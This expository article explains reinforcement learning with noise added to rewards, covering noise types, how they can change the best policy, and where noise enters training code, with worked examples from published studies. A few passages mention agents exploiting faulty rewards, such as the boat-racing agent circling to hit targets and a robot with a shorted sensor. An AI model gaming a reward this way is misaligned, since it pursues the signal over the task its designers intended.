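# Testing reinforcement learning with noise added to the reward

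## Why researchers add noise to rewards, and the learning process it disturbs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward is its only evidence of how well it is doing, so an unreliable reward could mislead it. To test this, researchers usually take a task whose rewards they trust, add a random number to every reward the agent receives in training, leave the algorithm unchanged, and then score the learned behaviour on the original rewards. The original reward, r, is called the clean reward, and the agent receives the noisy reward, r̃ = r + ε. The random number, ε, most often comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, and its standard deviation, σ, is the noise level.

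Fairly small amounts of reward noise can badly impair learning. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained A2C, a standard algorithm described below, on the Atari game Breakout, where the player scores by knocking out bricks with a ball. The average score per episode was 252 without noise. It fell to 223 at σ = 0.1, 114 at 0.2, 28 at 0.3 and just under 7 at 0.4, compared with 1.7 for a program that picked its moves at random. Even σ = 0.4 is less than half the value of the lowest-scoring brick, but the noise is added at every step, including the great majority on which the ball is in flight and the reward without noise is zero.

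### The learning loop

At each time step t the agent is in a state s_t (the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, say, or the image on a game screen). It takes an action a_t, receives a reward r_t and moves to a new state s_{t+1}. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions: it assigns each action a probability in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

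G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 2 give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Learning means finding a policy with as high a value as possible.

The agent has to estimate these values from experience, and most of the algorithms below do so with some version of the temporal-difference (TD) update:

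V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α [ r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) ]

Here α is the learning rate, r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) is the target, and the whole bracket is the TD error. Suppose the current estimates are 5 for this state and 6 for the next, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and the clean reward is 1. The target is 1 + 5.4 = 6.4, the TD error is 1.4, and the estimate rises to 5.14. Now suppose the reward has added noise with σ = 1, and the draw is −1.6. The agent receives −0.6, the target drops to 4.8, and the TD error becomes −0.2, so the estimate falls to 4.98 when it should have risen.

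Because the noise has a mean of zero, it leaves the average reward unchanged and cancels out over enough visits. But the agent uses its estimates before the noise has cancelled. It chooses its next actions from them and also uses them as targets for other states, so an error in one state's estimate spreads to those of neighbouring states.

### The algorithms

Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took towards r_t + γ max Q(s_{t+1}, a), the reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. DQN (deep Q-network) replaces the table with a neural network, which lets it handle inputs such as screen images, and trains that network on a store of past experience.

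A2C (advantage actor-critic) has a critic, which learns V by the TD update, and an actor, which is the policy. The actor makes an action more likely if the TD error after it was positive and less likely if it was negative, so a single noisy reward disturbs both the critic and the actor. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is similar, but it gathers longer stretches of experience, uses the value function mainly as a baseline for judging whether things went better than expected, and limits how far any one update can shift the policy.

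DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is designed for continuous actions such as motor torques. Its critic learns a Q-function much as DQN does. Its actor outputs a single action, which training shifts toward higher Q-values. TD3 and SAC, which also appear in this literature, are actor-critic methods too.

### The test beds

The same few tasks recur in almost every paper. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), HalfCheetah (a flat, two-legged runner) and Reacher (a two-jointed arm) are robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. The Atari tasks are console games from the 1970s and 1980s. The rules for the first five come from the Farama Foundation's page on each task in the documentation for Gymnasium, the standard library of such environments. The Atari cap is the default in EnvPool, a library that runs many environments in parallel.

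| Test bed | Clean reward at each step | Ends early if | Longest episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | +1 | the pole tips past 12° or the cart leaves the track | 500 steps (200 in the older version) |
| Hopper | +1 for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a small cost for effort | the torso drops too low or tilts too far | 1,000 steps |
| Walker2d | as Hopper | the torso leaves its allowed range of height or angle | 1,000 steps |
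| HalfCheetah | forward speed minus a cost for effort | never | 1,000 steps |
| Reacher | minus the distance to the target, minus a cost for effort | never | 50 steps |
| Atari | points scored in the game | the game is over | 27,000 steps, about 30 minutes of play |

Early endings give the agent information that reward noise does not affect. When an episode ends in failure, the value of the final state is zero by definition, as the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains. Reaching a time limit is different, because the task itself has not ended. For a CartPole agent that balances well, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step for a very long time is worth about 100, so the target is about 100 after an ordinary step and 1 after the step on which the pole falls. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 does little to hide a gap that size. HalfCheetah has no such gap, so the agent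 learns how well it is running only from the reward. An algorithm may therefore seem more robust on CartPole than it would on HalfCheetah at the same σ, though this is inferred from the update rule, not measured.

### Reward noise and other kinds of noise

Noise can also enter the loop at other points, and papers on "noisy" reinforcement learning often study one of those. Khraishi and Okhrati (2023), in *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the kinds of noise separately. Their code can disturb the reward, the observation (what the agent receives as the state) or the dynamics (what happens next, for instance by cutting an episode short). They leave out action noise, which DDPG and TD3 already add during training so that the agent tries new things. Pendrith's *On Reinforcement Learning of Control Actions in Noisy and Non-Markovian Domains*, an early comparison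 of five algorithms on a simulated pole and cart, used dynamics noise. At every step, Pendrith added random values to the cart's position and speed and to the pole's angle and its rate of change, which disturbed the physical system but did not change the reward rule.

Unlike the other kinds of noise, reward noise can do harm only through learning, because the trained policies in these benchmarks choose actions from states and do not take the reward as an input. Once training stops, noise in the reward changes the measured score but not the agent's actions, whereas noise in the observations can make even a perfectly trained policy choose the wrong action. The test therefore adds reward noise during training and removes it for scoring. Khraishi and Okhrati make this rule explicit by using a separate test environment with no noise of any kind.

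### Where real reward noise comes from

Sensors are the standard example of a source of noisy rewards. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, point to robots whose readings shift with temperature and lighting, and to human instructors whose feedback may differ drastically. Romoff and colleagues add that a human teacher may not respond at every step. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, list bugs and misjudgements in the program that evaluates the agent, and supervisors who are deceived.

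Few reward errors in practice look much like Gaussian noise centred on zero. A buggy grader, for example, tends to make the same mistake in the same place every time. Researchers still add artificial noise because they know exactly how much they have added and can use the clean reward for scoring.

An early experiment with real noise shows the difficulty of working without those two advantages. In 1997 Pendrith and Ryan, in *Estimator Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cheap six-legged robot called Stumpy to walk. The reward came from a PC mouse that the robot dragged behind it, and was positive for forward motion and negative for backward or sideways motion. The signal was very noisy, and its quality varied markedly with the floor surface. To deal with this, Pendrith and Ryan adjusted the learning rate separately for each estimate. Their rule raises the rate when successive errors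 keep the same sign, which suggests the estimate is wrong, and lowers it when the errors look unrelated, which suggests they are only noise. In one of their two set-ups the robot's speed was visibly steadier than with a fixed, hand-tuned rate, and in the other the new rule avoided a late collapse. But they report speed in "mickeys", the unit of mouse movement, so the score came from the same instrument as the noisy reward. Averaging such a score over many steps removes random jitter but not errors that depend on the floor.

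### From gridworlds to corrupted rewards

The experiment had roughly its modern form by 2006. In *Noisy reinforcements in Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Martín and colleagues used gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time from the top left corner to the bottom right. Reaching the goal earns +1, stepping off the board earns −1, and ordinary moves earn nothing. The researchers added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the rewards at σ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on boards of three sizes, with and without inner walls, for 18 settings in total. They counted a setting as a success only if every repeated run ended with a correct policy. Plain Q-learning succeeded in 3 of the 18, all on the smallest board. When they averaged the recent rewards for each state before passing them to the algorithm, it succeeded in 16.

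The pass mark is strict, since a setting fails if even one run goes badly, but the pattern makes sense. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the shortest route across a 10 × 10 board takes 18 moves and has a value of about 0.17 at the start. A route two moves longer has a value of about 0.14. The agent has to distinguish values that differ by 0.03 when each reward is typically off by 0.1 or more. On a 5 × 5 board, the same detour lowers the value by about 0.09, which is much easier to detect.

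Averaging works here because the noise doesn't raise or lower the reward on average. Everitt and colleagues studied what happens when this isn't guaranteed. Their "corrupt reward" model starts with an ordinary task whose clean rewards lie between 0 and 1. It then adds a corruption function, which turns the clean reward in each state into the one the agent observes. In their running example, a house robot finds that its reward sensor shorts out under the shower and then gives the maximum reading. Averaging doesn't help this robot because the reading is the same every time. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less clean reward the agent collects than the best policy for that environment would.

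Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if every clean reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a clean reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent must therefore behave the same way in both. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and in each world the best policy collects 90 and the worst collects 10. An agent that collects 70 in the first world has a regret of 20, its shortfall from the best policy. It collects 30 in the mirror world, where its regret is 60. The two regrets always add up to 80, so at least one is 40 or more, which is half the worst policy's regret. The robot therefore cannot tell from its observations whether the shower reward or the cake-baking reward is false.

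The result is not surprising, as Everitt and colleagues say, because a reward that can be wrong in any way carries no information. But it shows that every method for noisy rewards must assume something about the noise. Wang and colleagues, for instance, assume that each true reward value changes to each other value with a fixed probability that is the same in every state. The Gaussian test makes an assumption more favorable to the agent, that the errors average to zero in every state, so an agent that could sample each reward often enough would recover the clean one. A good score on that test is therefore evidence about jittery sensors, but not about the robot in the shower.

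## Kinds of injected noise, and which of them change the best policy

Noise can scatter rewards around their true values, which slows learning, or it can shift the average rewards, which may change which policy is best. An algorithm that learns well despite scatter may still fail when the averages shift. Papers report results on both as robustness to "noisy rewards", so comparing their numbers requires first working out how each kind of noise affects the expected reward.

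### The formulas

In the table, ω is the probability that the noise alters a step's reward at all.

| Noise | Noisy reward r̃ | Expected value of r̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian | r + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²) | r |
| Uniform replacement | with probability ω a draw from [−1, 1], otherwise r | (1 − ω) r |
| Zero replacement | with probability ω zero, otherwise r | (1 − ω) r |
| Confusion matrix | R_k with probability c_jk, when r = R_j | Σ_k c_jk R_k |
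| Generalised confusion matrix | r + ℓ(ỹ − y) | r + ℓ(mean of ỹ − y) |
| Random rescaling | with probability ω r × u, with u uniform on [α, β], otherwise r | r × [1 − ω + ω(α + β)/2] |

Romoff and colleagues tested the first three and linked each to a real fault: Gaussian noise to sensors, uniform replacement to sensor faults or a badly specified reward, and zero replacement to a lost signal or an unresponsive human teacher. A uniform draw from [−1, 1] averages zero, so both kinds of replacement shrink the expected reward by the same factor. At ω = 0.4, a clean reward of 2 becomes 1.2 on average under either.

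A confusion matrix suits tasks with a few possible rewards, R_0, R_1 and so on. Wang and colleagues build theirs as C = (1 − ω)I + ωN, where I leaves every reward unchanged and N determines what the altered rewards become. In their symmetric version, N reverses the list, so the lowest reward swaps with the highest.

In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) add noise to continuous rewards by dividing the reward range into n intervals of length ℓ, numbered from zero. If the clean reward is in interval y, the noise moves it to interval ỹ by adding (ỹ − y)ℓ. For example, if the range is 0 to 6 and n = 6, moving a reward of 2.3 from interval 2 to interval 4 changes it to 4.3. Chen and colleagues prove that this method can approximate any noise that keeps rewards inside the range, with an error of at most ℓ.

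Random rescaling comes from Khraishi and Okhrati, who multiply the reward by a random factor u, drawn from 0.8 to 1.2 or from 0.5 to 1.5. Both ranges average 1, so the expected reward does not change. The noise is proportional to the reward, so a reward of zero stays zero. Most steps of an Atari game give zero reward, so rescaling leaves them unchanged, while Gaussian noise does not.

### Why zero-mean noise leaves the best policy alone

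Take any fixed policy and write the noisy return as the clean return plus the accumulated noise:

Σ γ^t r̃_t = Σ γ^t r_t + Σ γ^t ε_t

Step t adds noise to the return only if the episode is still running. Whether it is still running depends on the earlier states and actions, and ε_t is independent of those. The expected noise that step t adds to the return is therefore γ^t × P(episode still running) × E[ε_t], which is zero because E[ε_t] is zero. Since this is true of every step, the expected noisy return equals the expected clean return. This holds for every policy, so the ranking of policies, including which is best, stays the same.

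The proof requires only that the noise average zero for every state and action, whatever came before. The noise therefore doesn't have to be Gaussian or have a constant σ, and multiplying the reward by a random factor that averages 1 also qualifies. But the result is about expectations, and an agent has only a finite sample, so it can fail to find the best policy even when the noise hasn't changed that policy, as A2C did when it collapsed on Breakout.

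### Multiplying the reward, and adding to it

If noise multiplies the expected reward by a positive constant c, it also multiplies every policy's expected return by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. At c = 0.6, for example, expected returns of 100 and 80 become 60 and 48. Uniform replacement on [−1, 1] and zero replacement both multiply the expected reward by 1 − ω, so neither changes the best policy as long as ω is below 1.

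Adding a constant b to the reward at every step can change the best policy. Without discounting, a policy whose episodes last T steps gains bT. If every episode has the same length, as in HalfCheetah and Reacher, all policies gain the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends, a positive b favours policies with longer episodes.

In a maze with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the exit, a direct route of 10 steps earns a total of −10, and wandering until a 100-step limit earns −100. Adding 2 to every reward changes these totals to +10 and +100, so wandering becomes the better policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes the general point that, in tasks like this one, adding a constant to every reward can turn the objective from reaching the goal into avoiding it. *DERAIL* (2020),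 a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that isolates the effect. In both tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. It should keep moving if every reward is +1 and end the episode if every reward is −1.

Agents can learn to prolong episodes when the reward is always positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studies agents whose reward comes from a network trained to distinguish their behaviour from an expert's. When that learned reward was always positive, the agents failed in every environment tested, and their episodes always ran to the time limit.

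Adding a constant to the reward can affect learning even when it doesn't change the best policy. In a task that never ends, adding b to every reward shifts every optimal Q-value by b/(1 − γ), as *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) explains. With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.5, the shift is 50. A network whose first estimates are near zero then starts far below the values it has to learn, which changes how it explores.

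Chen and colleagues treat noise as preserving the best policy whenever the expected noisy reward is ω₀r + ω₁, with ω₀ positive. That is right for fixed-length tasks, but it can fail in Hopper, Walker2d and CartPole, where a fall ends the episode. One of their noise types has this form. With probability ω, it replaces the reward with a uniform draw from the task's whole reward range, rather than from [−1, 1], so the expected reward becomes (1 − ω)r plus ω times the midpoint of the range. With a midpoint of 2 and ω = 0.4, for example, the noise would add an average of 0.8 per step just for keeping the episode going.

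In one-step tasks a constant can't do this harm, because every episode has the same length. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes a one-step recommendation task in which noise replaces the reward with a fixed value s with probability ω. With s = 0.5, more noise tended to raise the reported reward. The constant is enough to explain this, even if the policy doesn't improve. For example, a recommender that is right 20% of the time averages 0.23 at ω = 0.1 and 0.29 at ω = 0.3.

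### Flipped rewards in CartPole

Suppose the reward has two possible values, r₊ and r₋, and the noise flips the higher to the lower with probability e₊ and the lower to the higher with probability e₋. The gap between their expected values is then

(1 − e₊ − e₋)(r₊ − r₋)

While the two flip rates add up to less than 1, the better outcome still looks better on average. Above 1, it looks worse. (*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar turning point for language models trained with unreliable answer checkers.)

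CartPole has only one clean reward, +1 per step, so Wang and colleagues added −1 as the corrupted value. Each +1 becomes −1 with probability ω, and the expected reward is

(1 − ω)(+1) + ω(−1) = 1 − 2ω

The mean noisy reward per step is positive when ω is below 0.5. At 0.5 all policies have the same expected noisy return, and above it each further step lowers that return. At ω = 0.7 the mean is −0.4, so a perfect 200-step episode has an expected noisy return of −80, compared with −4 for one that ends after 10 steps. The best policy for the noisy reward is then to drop the pole as fast as possible.

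The clean scores below are out of 200 and come from unmodified algorithms trained on the flipped rewards. SARSA is a close relative of Q-learning, and dueling DQN is a variant of DQN with a different network. CEM (the cross-entropy method) tries batches of random policies and keeps those with the highest returns.

| Flip rate ω | Mean noisy reward | Q-learning | SARSA | CEM | DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
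| 0.1 | +0.8 | 170.0 | 165.2 | 98.1 | 187.2 | 187.8 |
| 0.3 | +0.4 | 134.9 | 144.4 | 28.8 | 173.4 | 168.6 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 56.6 | 12.6 | 19.2 | 17.2 | 11.8 |

The scores in the last row are low because the reward is reversed, not because the noise is heavier than in the row above. The variance of the flipped reward is 4ω(1 − ω), which is 0.84 at both ω = 0.3 and ω = 0.7. The two settings are the same learning problem with the sign of the reward reversed. DQN learns to maximize the reward it receives in both, so it scores 173 at ω = 0.3 and 17 at ω = 0.7. Pushing the cart steadily one way topples the pole in about ten steps, so the scores of 12 and 13 are close to the fastest possible failure.

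This also makes the ranking at ω = 0.7 misleading. Q-learning ranks fourth of five at ω = 0.3 and first at ω = 0.7, probably because it learned the noisy objective less thoroughly than the others. But CEM has already dropped to 29 at ω = 0.3, where balancing the pole is still the best policy, so a changed objective cannot explain that drop.

Wang and colleagues also tried averaging the noisy rewards before training on them. At ω = 0.3 this raised the average score of all five algorithms, with CEM rising from 29 to 44. At ω = 0.7 DQN scored 15.6, slightly worse than without averaging, because the mean noisy reward is −0.4 and averaging only estimates it more accurately. Their correction, which inverts the confusion matrix, brought DQN back to about 186.

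Such a correction has to use something besides the observed rewards, because the data at ω = 0.7 would look the same if the clean reward were −1 and 30% of readings flipped to +1. The no-free-lunch theorem rests on the same reasoning. CartPole above ω = 0.5 therefore tests whether a method can recover from a wrong objective, and shows very little about how well it tolerates variance. An unmodified algorithm could score 200 at these noise levels only by failing to maximise the reward it was given.

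### Flips with more than one clean reward

In most of the Atari games that Wang and colleagues use, the clean reward r after clipping is 1 on a scoring step and 0 otherwise. If rewards flip at the same rate ω in both directions, the expected reward is ω + (1 − 2ω)r, which changes the task even at low flip rates. At ω = 0.1, the agent collects an average of 0.1 on every step and another 0.8 when it scores, so staying alive for eight more steps is worth as much as scoring once. At ω = 0.3, fewer than two steps are enough. Whether this changes the best policy depends on the game, because staying alive is often also the way to score.

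At ω = 0.7 the agent gets 0.7 for each step and loses 0.4 whenever it scores, so it does best by surviving without scoring. PPO's average score in Seaquest, a submarine shooting game, fell from 849 at ω = 0.1 to 409 at 0.3 and 0.0 at 0.7. Random play scored 68 in the tests by Romoff and colleagues. An agent that avoided points would score zero, but so could one stuck on a single useless action.

With three or more reward values, noise can reverse the order of the average rewards at ω well below 0.5. Wang and colleagues' asymmetric noise includes a version in which each reward can turn into only one other, chosen at random. Suppose the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the noise turns 2 into 0 and 1 into 2. The order of 1 and 2 then reverses once ω passes one third. At ω = 0.4, a clean 2 averages 1.2 and a clean 1 averages 1.4, so the agent learns to prefer the worse outcome.

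The generalised confusion matrix can also give a lower clean reward a higher noisy average. One example uses the range from 0 to 6 again, with six intervals, ω = 0.5, and an altered reward equally likely to land in each of the other five intervals. A clean reward of 2.95 is in interval 2, where the average shift is +0.3, so it averages 3.25. A clean reward of 3.05 is in interval 3, where the average shift is −0.3, so it averages 2.75. The noisy average rises within each interval and drops at every boundary. A robot that earned 3.05 per step at top speed would therefore get a higher average noisy reward by slowing down slightly, even in a task of fixed length.

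### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more common than in a Gaussian. Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give financial prices, network routing times and errors in locating a device as examples. They simulate such rewards with a symmetric α-stable distribution, where a lower α gives heavier tails, and set α to 1.1. This noise has infinite variance, but its mean exists and is zero, so the proof above still applies and the best policy is unchanged.

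Averaging still works in principle, but it is extremely slow. The typical error of an average of n Gaussian readings is proportional to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 4 times as many readings. For α-stable noise, the exponent is −(1 − 1/α), or −1/11 at α = 1.1, so halving the error takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as many.

Zhuang and Sui use two estimates that are less sensitive to extreme readings than a plain average. The median of means splits the readings into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. If the blocks are (1, 0, 2), (1, 90, 2) and (0, 1, 2), their averages are 1, 31 and 1, so the median of means is 1, while the plain average of all nine readings is 11. The truncated mean counts any reading beyond a threshold as zero, and the threshold rises as readings accumulate.

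They added a truncation rule of this kind to DQN and tested it with heavy-tailed reward noise on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Over 24 seeds, DQN with truncation quickly reached a near-optimal policy. DQN with no limit on the rewards got stuck in worse policies, and so did DQN with rewards clipped to between −5 and 5, the best fixed range they found.

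In theory, the effect of noise depends on whether its variance is finite. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) proves that, for tasks with a linear structure, finite variance is enough to get regret bounds of the same order as for bounded rewards. Occasional large errors therefore don't necessarily make a task fundamentally harder in the long run, although they can still ruin a short training run.

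### Errors that persist or depend on behaviour

The noise so far is redrawn at every step. Suppose instead that each state gets one Gaussian draw and keeps it. The errors still average zero across states, but revisiting a state repeats its error. Let 100 states have a clean reward of 0.5 and one have 0.6, with σ = 0.1. The largest of 100 Gaussian draws is typically about 2.5σ, so some ordinary state will appear to have a reward of about 0.75. The agent will usually settle there or in another overrated state, because it maximizes the observed reward, and the highest observed rewards tend to have the largest positive errors.

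The buggy grader and the short-circuited sensor in the shower produce errors that persist in this way. Everitt and colleagues give another example, a boat-racing game in which the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. They rejected the assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because in all their examples the observed reward can be high where the true reward is close to zero. They also show that agents that reason explicitly about possible corruption can do almost as badly as possible, even when only a limited number of states are corrupt.

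Random errors can also change the best policy if their rate varies from state to state. Suppose one action always earns +1 but the noise flips 40% of its rewards to −1, while another earns +1 on 80% of tries and −1 on the rest, with no flips. The noise lowers the first action's average reward from 1 to 0.2, while the second's stays at 0.6. The agent will therefore choose the second action, which is worse, even though no flip rate exceeds one half.

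Experiments do not yet show how much this matters in practice. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns agents that learn a reward from someone's choices between pairs of clips. It compares errors spread evenly over the choices with seven kinds that depend on what the clips contain. With one algorithm on a simulated robot task, at a 10% error rate, the average return was 667 for even errors and between 472 and 1,721 for the other kinds. Most of the standard deviations were more than two thirds of the corresponding average, so the results are too variable to rank the noise types.

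Noise that is correlated in time is less dangerous, provided the agent cannot influence it. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a mobile phone network whose reward is minus the number of users with a poor connection. News, special events and traffic accidents drive demand up and down for long stretches, whatever the controller does. They split the reward into a part that comes from this outside process and a part that depends on the agent's actions, and show that for a fixed number of steps the value splits in the same way:

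V = V_outside + V_agent

If the noise is correlated across steps but actions don't affect it, the policy that maximises the original reward also maximises the total. Averaging the rewards still reduces the noise, but it takes longer. When the correlation between consecutive steps is 0.9 and decays geometrically over longer gaps, a long average needs about 19 times as many steps to be as accurate as with independent noise.

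The fixed number of steps matters because a controller that could see demand rising and end the episode early would improve its return without serving anyone better.

If the agent's behaviour affects the errors, the guarantee no longer holds. Zero replacement is meant to model a human teacher who sometimes fails to respond, but it assumes the teacher misses every kind of action equally often. Suppose a subtle good move deserves a reward of 1 and the teacher notices it 40% of the time, while a showier move deserves 0.6 and the teacher notices it 90% of the time. The average rewards are then 0.4 and 0.54. More feedback makes the agent's estimates of these averages more precise, so it becomes more confident that the showier move is better.

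## Where the noise enters the training code, and what its size means

Zero-mean noise leaves the best policy unchanged only if nothing distorts the noise before it reaches the learner. Most training code processes the reward several times between the simulator and the update, and the formula r̃ = r + ε describes noise added at any of those points. Where the noise is added can determine whether a σ of 0.4 has a negligible effect or ruins training.

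Much of this processing happens in wrappers, pieces of code around the environment that alter what passes through them. An Atari reward typically goes through frame skipping and clipping. A reward from a MuJoCo robot goes through neither but may be normalised. DQN and DDPG then store the reward in a replay buffer, while A2C and PPO use it soon after collecting it and then discard it.

### Frame skipping and clipping

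Atari agents usually choose an action once every four frames. The wrapper repeats the action, adds up the rewards from the four frames and passes on the total. If noise with standard deviation σ is added at every frame, the four independent draws add up to noise with a standard deviation of 2σ. So σ = 0.2 per frame is the same as σ = 0.4 per step. In the A2C results on Breakout, the score is 114 at σ = 0.2 and 7 at σ = 0.4.

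The next wrapper usually clips the reward by replacing the total with its sign, so the agent receives −1, 0 or 1 whatever the game's scoring system. Romoff and colleagues added their Atari noise after clipping. If they had added it before, even a tiny σ would have caused severe noise. A clean reward of 0 would have become a small random number, whose sign is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise on those steps would then have had a standard deviation of 1, whether σ was 0.4 or 0.001.

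Some code instead clips the noisy reward to a range, which biases the average of any reward near a limit. Suppose the upper limit and the clean reward are both 1. Clipping removes all the upward errors and keeps the downward ones, which lowers the average by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. At σ = 0.4, the average falls by 0.16.

Clipping biases noise that had a mean of zero, and whether this matters depends on the clipping range. With limits of −1 and 1, clean rewards of −1, 0 and 1 average −0.84, 0 and 0.84 after noise and clipping. This multiplies the average rewards by a constant, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies. With limits of 0 and 1, a clean 0 averages 0.16 and a clean 1 averages 0.84, so the agent is rewarded for staying alive, as with the flipped Atari rewards.

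### Normalisation

Rewards on the robot tasks vary widely in size, both between tasks and over the course of training, so many PPO implementations rescale them. The method in Stable Baselines' *Source code for stable_baselines.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* keeps a running discounted sum of past rewards,

R_t = γ R_{t−1} + r_t

and divides each reward by the standard deviation of R over training so far. It doesn't subtract the mean, which would amount to adding a constant to every reward.

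The normalised reward is often very small. If a robot earns a steady reward of r for 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, R climbs from near zero to about 100r, and its standard deviation over the episode is about 20r. The normalised reward is then about r/(20r) = 0.05, whatever r is.

Noise that enters before this step also goes into R, and raises its variance by σ²/(1 − γ²), or about 50σ². For a HalfCheetah that earns 1.39 per step, the divisor is 28 without noise. At σ = 4 the divisor rises to 40, the normalised reward falls from 0.05 to 0.035, and the standard deviation of the noise is scaled down from 4 to 0.10. The noise is still about 2.9 times the reward, because both are divided by the same number. However large σ is, the standard deviation of the noise after normalisation can't go much above 0.14, because the divisor grows with σ.

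Noise added after normalisation doesn't shrink. At σ = 0.4 it is eight times as large as a steady reward of 0.05. Noise added before normalisation would need σ = 11 to reach the same ratio on this HalfCheetah.

### Storage and the update

A replay buffer keeps each step so that the algorithm can train on it many times. If the environment adds the noise, the buffer stores r̃, and the step carries the same error every time the algorithm uses it. If the training loop adds the noise after fetching a step from the buffer, each use gets a new draw. If the algorithm uses a step 200 times, the average reward over those uses is off by about σ with stored noise, but only by about σ/√200, or σ/14, with redrawn noise.

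Redrawing the error therefore makes the test much easier and not very realistic. A real sensor gives one reading per event, and the code can redraw the error only because it has kept the clean reward. Stored errors can last a long time. In Chen and colleagues' DQN runs on CartPole, the buffer could hold every step of training, so a bad reading from the first episode would still be there at the end. Other visits to similar states get new draws, and the network can average over those if it doesn't fit the individual errors first.

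PPO has no replay buffer, but it makes several passes over each batch of experience before discarding it, so the same distinction applies within a batch. PPO also typically rescales the advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the value function predicted. It subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch's standard deviation. CleanRL's *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)* lists this normalisation among its 13 core implementation details, and some language-model training does something similar within groups of answers. If the clean advantages have a standard deviation of 1 and noise adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, the total standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. Dividing by that shrinks the useful part to 45% of its former size.

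### Two studies of Gaussian noise that disagree

Romoff and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both trained unmodified PPO on the same four robot tasks with Gaussian reward noise, as a baseline for methods that learn to predict the reward. Chen and colleagues describe their noise as the same kind that Romoff and colleagues used. These are the clean returns:

| Task | Romoff, σ = 0 | Romoff, σ = 0.1 | Romoff, σ = 0.4 | Chen, σ = 0 | Chen, σ = 1.0 | Chen, σ = 2.0 |
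|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,392 | 977 | −131 | 2,621 | 3,097 | 2,453 |
| Hopper | 1,855 | 1,690 | 844 | 2,123 | 2,702 | 2,679 |
| Walker2d | 2,341 | 1,412 | 400 | 2,223 | 2,117 | 1,933 |
| Reacher | −6.5 | −17.3 | −29.1 | −4.9 | −9.2 | −10.3 |

In one study on HalfCheetah, noise with σ = 0.4 lowered PPO's score most of the way to that of random play, which is −272. In the other study, five times as much noise made little difference. Even the small drop from 2,621 to 2,453 may be chance, because the score at σ = 1.5 was 2,660 and the standard errors at all three noise levels are around 200 or more.

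The two studies disagree on uniform noise as well as Gaussian noise. Both tested replacing rewards with values drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], at the same rates. With 40% of rewards replaced, PPO scored −432 on HalfCheetah in the first study and 2,928 in the second.

Romoff and colleagues most likely added noise to rewards that the code had already normalised. The best evidence comes from a side experiment in which they measured how far noisy rewards were from the true ones. When the noise replaces a reward with zero, the squared error on that step is the reward squared, so dividing the average squared error by the share of rewards replaced gives the average squared reward. On Hopper, with 90% replaced, this is 0.018/0.9 = 0.02, so a typical "true" reward was about 0.14. But Hopper's raw reward includes +1 per step for staying upright, so these can't be the raw rewards. On HalfCheetah, the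 same calculation gives a typical reward of about 0.06, close to the 0.05 that normalisation would produce.

The main results also fit this. Replacing 90% of HalfCheetah's rewards with zeros left PPO with a score of 1,239, while replacing 10% with random draws from [−1, 1] cut the score to 293. This difference is harder to explain if the reward was around 1.4 per step than if it was around 0.06, because in the second case the draws were typically about ten times as large as the rewards they were mixed with.

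There is weaker evidence in the code. Romoff and colleagues built on Ilya Kostrikov's PyTorch implementation of PPO. In *pytorch-a2c-ppo-acktr*, an annotated copy of an implementation of the same name, the developer tttor notes that both rewards and observations go through the normaliser. The published returns are in raw units, but this is compatible with the explanation because code can log the reward before rescaling it. In *mujoco wrappers*, for example, the monitor that records episodes sits inside the normaliser.

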